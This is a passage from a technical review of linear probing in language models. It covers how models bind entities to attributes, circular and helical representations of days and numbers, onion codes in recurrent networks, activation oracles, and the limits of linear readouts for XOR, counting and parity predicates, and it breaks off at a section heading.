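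To locate the tags, Feng and colleagues removed the difference between them, so that the model did no better than chance at matching two people to their countries. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name's activation and one to a country's, would help the model answer correctly again. In a model whose activations have 5,120 entries, this identified 50 dimensions that were enough: swapping their contents between two names made the model swap the countries.

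The probes were fitted on simple template sentences about two people, but they also worked on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. Measured by the overlap between extracted and true facts, they did about as well as asking the model directly, but on the Spanish stories they recovered all six facts significantly less often. When the text had three people, comparing tags did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

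Because the second step multiplies two activations, a propositional probe is not a linear probe, and its successes don't count towards linear coverage.

### Roles and fillers

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes the tags in more detail. It found that two directions account for much of the binding, one for the entity's position in the text (first, second and so on) and one for the relation. Together they form a grid, and moving an activation from one cell to another switched the model's answer to the attribute belonging to the new cell.

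*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) proposes a general formula for such structure, taken from older work on tensor products. The formula writes an activation as a sum of pairs, f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …, where each f is a filler, such as "actor", and each r is a role, such as "subject of the sentence". Here ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. For example, "actor" could be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), with "subject" as (1, 0) and "object" as (0, 1).

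| Sentence | actor–subject | actor–object | chef–subject | chef–object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The chef will see the actor. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both sentences have the same words, but a linear probe can tell them apart by reading a single cell. This also works for longer vectors, as long as no role's vector is a linear combination of the others.

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences of this form with 77 occupations and five verbs, reading the activation at the full stop. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They also calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from the fitted formula, and these were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way.

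A fixed direction can therefore be used to read some bound facts, depending on what the roles are. If the model had a role for "the nurse's country", a probe could read whether the nurse lives in France from one cell of the table. If the role is only "the second person's country", as the grid of positions suggests, reading that fact also requires determining whether the nurse is the second person. Zhang and McCoy's sentences don't show which kind of role is more common in ordinary text, because each had a single subject and object in fixed places.

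## Which properties does a flat cut miss?

A model can keep track of a fact such as "the nurse lives in France" without giving it a fixed direction. Researchers have found other exceptions to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, including concepts laid out on circles, helices and other curves, and a code that depends on the lengths of vectors. These findings refute the claim that every concept has a single direction of its own. They have less effect on the fraction of predicates that can be read linearly, because a flat cut can still pick out many parts of a curve.

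### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar directions in SAE dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then plotted the part of each activation that came from a single group. In both models, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

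To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

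The circle doesn't determine how the model does the sum. GPT-2 has circles too but solved only 8 and 10 of the problems. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary base-10 numbers, then converts the total back to a month.

Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional concepts that they could interpret. They don't know whether such concepts are rare or whether their method missed them.

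### Seven days and 128 predicates

The seven days of the week can be labelled positive or negative in 2⁷ = 128 ways, and "is at the weekend" is one of them. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives only when the positives are next to each other on the circle. There are seven such blocks of each size from one to six, which makes 42. Adding the labellings "every day" and "no day" gives 44, the same as Cover's count.

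When the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a straight line can separate the day that satisfies "is Monday" from the others, but it can't do the same for the two days that satisfy "is Monday or Thursday". Any line that leaves Monday and Thursday on the same side also leaves either Tuesday and Wednesday on that side, or Friday, Saturday and Sunday.

A predicate that no line can separate may still have a fairly high AUROC. If all seven days are equally common, the best direction in the plane has an AUROC of 0.60 for "is Monday or Thursday" and 0.80 for "is Monday or Wednesday". At a threshold of 0.75, the second predicate would count as linearly readable.

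The share of separable labellings, 34%, is also weak evidence about the predicates people would write down. "Is a working day" and "is at the weekend" both describe blocks of neighbouring days. Exceptions are harder to find, but one is "begins with T", which is true of Tuesday and Thursday.

### Circles that leave the plane

A linear probe can use thousands of entries, so it isn't limited to the plane in which the circle appears. If Monday and Thursday lay slightly above that plane and the other days slightly below it, a flat cut could separate those two days from the rest. The table shows how many labellings a flat cut can produce when the seven points are in general position in more dimensions.

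| Dimensions | Separable labellings, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 84 |
| 4 | 114 |
| 5 | 126 |
| 6 | 128 |

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that both circles weave up and down instead of lying in a plane. They found similar bent curves for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for colours and dates in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors.

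They suggest that models bend these curves because bending makes more properties available to the next layer, which starts by taking weighted sums. If years lay along a straight line, a probe could read "is after 1950" but not "is in the 1940s", which needs a cut at each end. Now suppose the activation holds both the year z and its square. The expression

(z − 1939.5)(1949.5 − z)

is positive only for the years 1940 to 1949, and multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of z and z² plus a constant. A linear probe can therefore read the decade. "Is in the 1920s or the 1960s" needs four cuts, and so powers of z up to the fourth.

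The same reasoning applies to the days of the week. Two dimensions are enough for one block of neighbouring days. If the curve bends in the right way, four are enough for two separate blocks and six for three. Seven days can form at most three separate blocks, so six dimensions cover every predicate about the day of the week. "Is Monday or Thursday" picks out two blocks, so it needs at most four dimensions.

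A probe can use these extra dimensions only if the differences between days are large compared with other variation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured that variation in Llama-3.1-8B, using nearly 50,000 web excerpts that each ended in the name of a day. Within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of a radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 of the radius.

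If the scatter is bell-shaped and equal in all directions, a probe confined to the plane would have an AUROC of about 0.90 for "is Monday" on the raw activations and 0.98 after the subtraction. A probe that uses every entry could do some of this correction itself if other entries carry information about the shift.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral 7B's activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

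Most of the information about the time of day lay along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. Moving an activation along that direction changed the model's predicted time by one to two hours, while moving it halfway to the next day on the circle changed the prediction by at most about a minute. A linear probe could probably read "is late in the day" in these sentences.

### Numbers and character counts

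Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more elaborate curve for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a straight line and each value of T adds a circle, so together they form a kind of helix. To test this fit, the researchers gave GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed and inserted the point on the fitted helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for inserting the entire original activation.

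A linear probe can read many predicates about numbers from such a helix. The straight line gives "is greater than 50", and the circle with period 2 gives "is even". The circle with period 10 gives "ends in 7", because the ten last digits are the corners of a ten-sided figure and a line can cut off the corner for 7. The helix has no circle with period 3, so a flat cut would do little better than chance on "is a multiple of three". A probe could still reach an AUROC of about 0.85 for "is a prime number" from the last digit alone, since all primes except 2 and 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

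A flat cut through the helix can produce at most about 2³⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of these numbers, by Cover's count. The full activation probably allows more. The helix did worse than a summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that the activations have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example closest to ordinary text: how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must count the characters since the last line break, although its input is tokens of varying length. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Replacing one count's position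 on the curve with another's changed whether the model broke the line.

Despite the twists, a linear regression on the activations accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a probe could read "the line has more than 40 characters so far" for most lines. "The line has exactly 42 characters" is harder, because probes fitted to individual counts were typically off by about five characters. A probe for that predicate could still have a high AUROC, because most lines in a varied collection would be more than five characters away from 42.

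Whether the next word fits on the line depends on its length and the space left. Near the end of the model, the activations for these two quantities lie along curves in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat cut can compare them. Gurnee and colleagues placed such a cut using only average activations, and it predicted line breaks in real data with an AUROC of 0.91.

Choosing the right quantities to probe for mattered here, as it did in Othello. The researchers made little progress with probes at first, and later realised they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

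### When position depends on size

A flat cut fails more completely in an example from recurrent networks. These are an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores everything in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to repeat up to nine tokens, each drawn at random from 30 symbols. Their smallest networks, with vectors of 48 and 64 entries, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly.

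In a linear code, each position would have its own dimensions, and editing those dimensions would change one token in the output. Such edits almost never worked in the two smallest networks. These networks seemed to use the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and to encode its position in the size of its contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the largest contribution, like an outer layer, before it can read the next.

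To see why a linear probe fails here, suppose a network stores two tokens in a single number. An A in the first position adds 1 and a B subtracts 1, while in the second position they add and subtract 0.4.

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A A | 1.4 |
| A B | 0.6 |
| B A | −0.6 |
| B B | −1.4 |

A threshold of zero identifies the first token perfectly, but no threshold identifies the second, because sequences ending in A and B alternate down the table. A decoder that first identifies the first token can subtract 1 for A or −1 for B, then read the second token from the sign of the remainder.

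Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping one symbol for another, scaled to its position. These edits worked 83% and 87% of the time in the two smallest networks. In the 64-entry network, linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes that predicted all the tokens at once failed to recover the sequence, but probes that read one token at a time, using each answer to find the next, succeeded. So the information may still be in the activation even when a nonlinear probe fails.

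Onion representations are the clearest counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but they may have little bearing on large language models. In networks with 512 or more entries, the linear edits worked at least 91% of the time. Small networks that didn't receive their own previous outputs as input also learned linear codes. Csordás and colleagues think onion representations could arise in transformers, where many features share limited space, but they didn't test any transformers.

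### How much do nonlinear readers add?

If many describable properties had codes like these, nonlinear probes would often beat linear ones by a wide margin. They did for black and white discs in Othello, but on the 113 existing datasets logistic regression, which is linear, was most often the best of the five kinds of probe.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tried harder to benefit from nonlinearity. They trained recursive feature machines, which score a new activation by its similarity to the training examples and gradually learn which directions matter most for that comparison. They also combined layers by measuring the last token's activation at every layer along a few learned directions and feeding all the measurements to a second classifier.

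Three of the seven benchmarks concern false statements in a model's output. A fourth takes questions that tend to provoke such statements and sorts them into six types, and the others concern harmful requests, toxic messages and truthfulness. The table gives the best results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages, with accuracy in the first four rows and F1 in the last three.

| Benchmark | One layer, linear | One layer, nonlinear | All layers, linear | All layers, nonlinear |
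|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 92.8 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| HaluEval, general | 80.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| FAVA | 62.6 | 63.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 68.6 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 78.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| ToxicChat | 64.8 | 56.6 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| TruthGen | 88.7 | 88.1 | 89.0 | 87.0 |

Beaglehole and colleagues credit nonlinear learning with most of their best results, but they classify a detector as nonlinear if any part of its training was nonlinear. In several of their best detectors, the recursive feature machine only finds the directions, and a linear regression combines the activations' projections onto them. The output is a weighted sum of the activations' entries, so these detectors are listed as linear in the table.

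With this classification, nonlinear readers have no consistent advantage. At a single layer, they scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks, by 1 to 3 points. With all layers, they scored clearly higher only on ToxicChat. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the linear detectors scored slightly higher on all three benchmarks in the last rows. The FAVA and HaluEval-Wild scores varied by about 3 to 9 points between random data splits, so small differences on those two benchmarks mean little.

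Using more layers improved the linear detectors by up to 6 points on six of the seven benchmarks. A detector that uses several layers falls outside the single-layer definition of coverage, but it is still linear. A nonlinear method can also be good at finding a linear probe. On FAVA, directions from the recursive feature machine gave 68.4%, compared with 66.1% for directions from linear regression.

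Seven safety benchmarks are a narrow sample, and they include no predicates like "A4 holds a black disc". More flexible probes also need more data, so they may do worse than linear ones on small datasets even when the property is encoded nonlinearly.

Some evidence for nonlinear codes comes from attempts to change models' behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tried to strengthen 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat by adding to the activations the difference between the means of positive and negative examples. This worked less reliably for behaviours whose positive and negative examples overlapped along that direction, and Braun suggests that many of these behaviours have nonlinear representations. But a linear probe can still work well when examples overlap along the difference of means, as the cooking example showed.

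### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle, introduced by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, is a much more powerful nonlinear reader. Researchers start with a copy of the language model they want to study, insert the original's activations where the copy would normally process words, and train the copy to answer questions about those activations in ordinary words. In principle, one could test thousands of predicates this way without building a concept dataset for each.

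The main difficulty is that an oracle's answers also depend on its own training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and avoided saying it. They then trained oracles on these models' activations and asked the oracles for the word.

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was much worse at finding "leaf" than oracles trained on other models. In the setting with the largest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word. When close associations also counted, the last figure rose to 51%, still far below the original oracle's 99%.

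Linear probes could still identify the word from the oracle's activations, and further tests traced the failure to the later steps that turn those activations into an answer. An oracle's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a linear probe can read. When an oracle misses a property, the problem may lie in the oracle, especially if the property was always present during its training.

The linear probe results on the secret-word models call for similar caution. The probes identified the words almost perfectly, but examples from the same trained model appeared in both the training and test sets. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that a probe could therefore succeed by detecting which model an activation came from.

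### When the reader does the work

A reader's success can also mislead, because a powerful enough reader can compute the property itself. Suppose activations from an early layer still identify every word of a sarcastic text. An oracle with eight billion parameters could recover the words and detect the sarcasm from them, even if the model under study had never distinguished sarcasm from sincerity. Its correct answer would show only that the activations held enough information about the words.

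In the guessing game, for example, many of the activations came from hints the model had written about its secret word. An oracle could guess the word from the hint, as a human player would. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore also used activations from controlled texts that offered little or no clue. The original oracle still did well on these texts when the secret-word models had learned to give hints, so it must have used more than the visible words. It did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the secret.

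The more powerful the reader, the less its coverage reveals about the model. If the activations preserved the whole text, an ideal reader could answer exactly those predicates that anyone could answer from the text. A figure for nonlinear coverage therefore means little unless it is reported with the power of the reader and the same reader's results on a simpler input, such as the embeddings or, as in the Othello study, the activations of a network with random weights.

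This objection applies less to the onion representations. The network has to recover the tokens to repeat them, and the probe that recovered them one at a time had the same design as the network's own output stage. Such a probe extracts what the network itself can extract, even though no flat cut can.

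## Do longer and more complicated descriptions become unreadable?

Most predicates researchers have tested are short, such as "is about cooking" or "is spam". People also write longer descriptions, such as "is a complaint in French about a late delivery that doesn't ask for a refund", which join simpler properties with words like "and", "not" or "exactly two of". Whether a linear probe can read the combination depends more on these joining words than on the number of properties.

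### Adding up the readings

Linear probes for k simple properties can be added to test whether all k hold, if their errors are small enough. The result is still a linear probe, because a sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Suppose each probe reads within e of 1 when its property holds and within e of 0 when it doesn't. The total is then at least k − ke if all k properties hold, and at most k − 1 + ke if at least one fails. A threshold of k − ½ separates the two cases whenever ke is below ½, so an error of 0.05 allows up to nine properties.

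Lowering the threshold to ½ turns "all of these" into "at least one of these", as with the French questions earlier. A threshold of 2½ gives "at least three of these".

This argument holds only if the readings are close to 0 and 1, which a good classifier doesn't guarantee. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that two properties can each be linearly separable while their combination is not, even after another layer of processing. For example, suppose one entry of the activation gives a text's length and another its date, both evenly spread. "Is longer than average" and "is more recent than average" can each be read by checking whether one entry is above a cutoff. The texts with both properties fill one quarter of a square, which no straight line can separate from the rest. But the sum of the two entries still has an AUROC of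 0.97 for the combination, so the combination would count as linearly readable at any of the usual thresholds.

### Near misses

The choice of negatives matters even more for long descriptions than for short ones. Suppose each simple probe has an AUROC of 0.95, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance. Adding the probes' readings then gives these scores for texts that meet every condition.

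| Conditions | AUROC against texts that meet none | AUROC against texts that miss exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.79 |
| 9 | above 0.999 | 0.71 |

Longer descriptions are easier to read when the probe is tested against unrelated texts, because each condition adds a difference that the probe can use. They are harder to read when the other texts meet all but one of the conditions, because the probe must detect the missing condition despite errors in its readings of all of them. A study that tested "is a complaint in French about a late delivery" only against random web pages would find it highly readable, but a probe that detected only French could do almost as well.

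Search models show a similar decline. *MultiConIR* (2025) tested 13 of them on queries with one to ten conditions, and performance fell as the number of conditions grew. The smallest drop was 6.13%, for GritLM-7B. Like the LIMIT dataset, this is only indirect evidence about probes. Rerankers, which read the query and the document together, also declined, so the limits of flat cuts can't be the whole cause.

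### Exactly one of two

"Mentions a dog or a lawsuit, but not both" is an exclusive or (XOR), which is harder. Let a and b be perfect readings of the two properties, each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of a and b separates the texts with exactly one property from the rest, because whatever the weights, the scores for (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0,0) and (1,1). This is also why no linear probe could pick out the black discs in Othello.

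If the four combinations of properties a and b are equally common, any weighted sum of a and b has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on their XOR. If a text with only a outscores a text with neither, the weight on a is positive, so a text with both also outscores a text with only b. Each correctly ranked pair is therefore matched by an incorrectly ranked one. A threshold can still classify three of the four cases correctly, so 75% accuracy on XOR is not evidence that the model represents it.

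The problem goes away if the activation has one more dimension that is 1 when both properties hold, because the probe can subtract it twice.

| a | b | Both | a + b − 2 × both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each reading is off by up to e, the total can be off by up to 4e, so a threshold of ½ works as long as e is below 0.125.

XOR is a serious obstacle only for properties that often occur together. When both properties are rare, the extra dimension adds little. For example, if each holds independently in 1% of texts, only one text in 10,000 has both, and the plain sum a + b has an AUROC of 0.9999 for "exactly one".

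### Alice, Bob and the banana

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, tested in 2024 whether language models have such extra dimensions for unrelated properties. He expected them not to. He took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on 80% of the statements, using LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop.

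The statements varied in whether they began with "Alice", whether they contained "not", and whether they were true. In every case Marks tried, a linear probe read the XOR of two of these properties with perfect or almost perfect accuracy on held-out statements. He got similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

One of these XORs is less arbitrary than it looks. "Is true or contains 'not', but not both" holds exactly when the city is in the country named, which is a natural thing for a model to compute. As in Othello, which property is simple and which is a combination depends partly on wording. "Begins with 'Alice' or contains 'not', but not both" can't be restated as a simple property in this way.

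As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because the same token always has the same embedding. But the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% accuracy possible without an extra dimension. So the result depends on something the model learned in training.

This result may not hold everywhere. In a preliminary attempt with a different model, another researcher used 100,000 Amazon reviews, each with one of the same two names in front. Probes identified the name and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR, as one would expect if the model had no dimension for the XOR.

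### Where the extra dimension could come from

One possible source is the random mixing of features in a wide layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights can make "both hold" readable for every pair of its inputs at once, if the layer is wide enough and few inputs are active. In a simplified version, every weight is +1 or −1, and each neuron outputs the sum of the weights of its active inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. For any two inputs A and B, there are four kinds of neuron, depending on the weights they give A and B.

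| Weights for A and B | Output if only A holds | Output if only B holds | Output if both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the outputs in the first two rows and subtracting those in the last two gives 0 when only one input holds and 2 when both do. With many neurons of each kind, the effects of other active inputs roughly cancel out.

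Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's findings, but his shuffled control counts against it, because the shuffled model was also a random network and its XOR was not readable. The theorem covers "sufficiently wide" layers, so it may not apply to LLaMA's. In a small simulation by another researcher, random networks made XORs readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

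Interference between learned features would fit the control better. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so a head that attends to "not" has less left for "Alice". The model's representation of "Alice" would then differ slightly between negated and plain statements. In thousands of dimensions, a probe can detect a small but systematic difference. Marks leaned towards a related idea, that many learned features each correlate weakly with "both hold" and a probe can add up these weak signals.

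Models may also compute some XORs because they are useful. The word "not" reverses the truth of a sentence, so combining it with other properties would be useful to a model. This explanation is much less convincing for "true" and "banana", unless models compute many combinations early in case later layers need them.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose claim had prompted the experiments, did not find the results so surprising. He argued that XOR directions, whether they arise by accident or because they are occasionally useful, should be weaker than directions for the basic properties, and should fade as more properties are combined. Marks's plots support the first prediction. "Not" and "Alice" appear along the first and third largest directions of variation in the activations, while their XOR is visible only from the sixth onwards.

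A later experiment on small networks also fits Shah's view. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, to compute whether both inputs in each pair were active. The networks learned a solution in which all 1,000 neurons contribute to every output, and a linear readout can get XOR from the same neurons. With the typical weights Newgas reports, reading XOR takes a total weight of about 13 on one group of neurons, whereas reading a single input takes no more than 4 on any group. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they fit a probe, which favours the single inputs. Newgas also notes that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs in a combination. When ten or more inputs were active at once, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

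### There isn't room for every XOR

Marks's experiments involved only a handful of properties. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a proof that implies a limit for larger numbers. The limit applies to N predicates that are coded as +1 or −1, uncorrelated with one another, and each true of half the texts. Any score a linear probe can compute from a 4,096-entry activation is a combination of at most 4,097 basic functions, counting the constant. If these functions are uncorrelated and scaled to the same size, the squared correlations of each one with the N predicates add up to at most 1, so together they account for at most 4,097 units of variance, shared among the N predicates.

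A thousand independent properties, each true of half the texts, form 499,500 pairs. Linear probes can capture, on average, at most 0.8% of the variance in each pair's XOR. If the probes' scores follow bell curves, fewer than 2% of these XORs could reach an AUROC of 0.90. No arrangement of a model's activations can make every pair's XOR linearly readable at this scale.

The limit doesn't apply to rare properties, because their XORs are strongly correlated with the properties. Rarity is also why Hänni and colleagues can fit so many combinations into one layer, since they assume that few inputs are active.

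### Probes on new kinds of text

Readable XORs could make a probe unreliable on texts unlike those in its training set. Suppose a probe for "is true" is trained only on statements about history, then applied to statements about geography. "Is true" and its XOR with "is about geography" always agree on the history statements, so the training data can't distinguish them and the probe uses both directions, even though the two always disagree on the geography statements.

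The harm depends on the relative strength of the XOR direction. If the activation moves by ±1 along "is true" and by ±r along the XOR, the difference of means weights these two directions in the ratio 1 to r. True history statements then score 1 + r² and true geography statements score 1 − r², with the signs reversed for false ones. If both directions are equally strong, every geography statement scores zero and the probe can only guess. If the XOR is half as strong, the scores are ±1.25 on history and ±0.75 on geography, so the probe still gets every statement right but tolerates less noise on geography.

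In Marks's data, a truth probe fitted to "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but a probe fitted to plain statements worked less well on negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes fitted to plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

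### Counting

A description such as "mentions exactly two of these five things" needs two thresholds, because the sum of the five readings must be neither too low nor too high. If the five properties are independent and each holds in half the texts, ranking texts by how few of the properties they have gives an AUROC of 0.73. To do much better, a probe needs dimensions in which the model has already done some of the counting.

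Poulis and colleagues come closest to measuring how readability changes with complexity. They fitted linear probes for whether a statement is true and made the statements harder step by step.

| Statement | Result for a probe fitted to the same kind |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | almost perfect |
| Paris is not in Australia | almost perfect |
| Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | almost perfect |
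| Exactly 2 of these 2 cities are in France | almost perfect |
| Exactly 2 of these 5 cities are in Germany | AUROC 0.82 at layer 25 |

The statement about two cities requires no real counting, since the model only has to check that both are in France. Scores began to fall with lists of three. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes separated correct from incorrect equations when the equations had one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but the two groups became increasingly mixed with two or three operations. When the researchers asked the model whether the equation was correct, the probe for three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59.

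Poulis and colleagues point out that harder statements are also longer, so length could account for part of the decline. They did not check whether the model could answer correctly. The result is also hard to apply to descriptions, because the predicate was always "is true" and only the texts became more complicated. A statement that begins "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" specifies what to count before the list starts. But a predicate such as "names exactly two German cities" does not appear in the text, so it could be harder to read from the model's activations on an ordinary list of cities.

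*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth probes fitted to simple statements on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes worked on both, but on three of the topics they did notably better with "and". The difference doesn't follow from the logic, since both can be computed by applying a threshold to the sum of the two statements' truth values. The paper suggests that Llama-3.1-8B may have more difficulty interpreting "or".

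### Odd or even

Parity extends XOR to longer lists of properties. A parity predicate is true when an odd number of the listed properties hold. This is the clearest case in which a linear probe must fail on a predicate with a fairly short description. A list of m properties has 2^m possible combinations of true and false, and 2^m parity predicates, one for each selection of properties from the list. A 2002 theorem by Jürgen Forster, cited in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026), shows that reading all of these predicates without error takes at least 2^(m/2) dimensions.

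For 25 properties, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than the 4,097 available to a probe with a constant. If a collection includes texts with every combination of these properties, at least one parity predicate over them is not perfectly readable, whatever the model's activations are. That predicate can be written in about a hundred words.

Far fewer dimensions are enough for long lists if the probe may make some mistakes and the researcher may refit it for each collection of texts. Bindua and colleagues prove that a list of m properties then needs at most about m raised to a multiple of √m dimensions, which for large m is much less than 2^(m/2). For 25 properties, however, m^√m is already about 10 million, so their result doesn't show whether 4,096 dimensions would be enough for approximate reading.

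Hsu's bound shows that most parities must be nearly unreadable well before that. With 20 independent properties, each true of half the texts, there are about a million parities, and linear probes can capture at most 0.4% of their variance on average. This supports Shah's expectation that XORs of many features fade, at least when the features are common. But few people would describe a text by whether an odd number of 20 properties are true of it.

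### How long is too long?

Counting descriptions gives a much weaker limit than parity does. A flat cut in 4,096 dimensions can, by Cover's count, divide a million texts in at most about 2^38,400 ways. If each extra word multiplies the number of meaningful descriptions by 100, as assumed earlier, descriptions outnumber these divisions only when they reach about 5,800 words. Requiring every text to score at least 0.1 away from the cut lowers the limit to about 2,100 words. Beyond either length, the readable share would fall rapidly toward zero, since ten more words would multiply the number of descriptions by 10^20 without adding any divisions.

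Even these figures assume that different descriptions match different texts, but long descriptions often match none. If a description has six conditions and each independently holds for one text in ten, about one text in a million meets all six, and a researcher would have no positive examples to test a probe on.

Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether readability declines at ordinary lengths, say between three words and thirty. No published study appears to vary the length of the description while holding the texts and the simple properties fixed. It would be better to vary the number of conditions and the way they are joined than the number of words, because a linear probe is trained on the labels and not on the description itself. A wordier phrasing of "is about cooking" makes no difference unless it changes how someone labels the texts.

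An experiment could start with 20 simple properties that probes already read well and that can occur in any combination, such as the language, the tense, the tone and whether the text mentions a dog. A language model would write texts for randomly chosen combinations of these properties, and people would check a sample of the labels. The researchers would build descriptions by joining two to ten conditions with "all of", "exactly one of", "exactly two of" or "an odd number of". They would draw about 100 descriptions for each rule and number of conditions, which would keep the margin of error on each coverage figure to at most about 10 percentage points.

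The researchers should train every probe on the same number of texts and report scores against unrelated texts separately from scores against near misses. They should also compare each probe with the best weighted sum of the 20 simple readings. If the probe does no better than that sum, the model probably has no separate linear representation of the combination, even when the description is readable.

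## Does it matter how abstract the property is and which layer is read?

There is only weak evidence that linear probes have more trouble with abstract properties, such as "is unjust", than with concrete ones, such as "mentions a dog". This is partly because "abstract" can mean at least four things: far from any particular words, high in a hierarchy of categories, evaluative, or dependent on inference. Probes read some properties of each kind well, and some of their failures come from disputed labels or from questions the model can't answer. The choice of layer has a clearer effect. Probes for nine properties all had an AUROC below 0.90 at the first layer of Google's Gemma-7B, but six reached 0.90 two thirds of the way through the model.

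### Far from particular words

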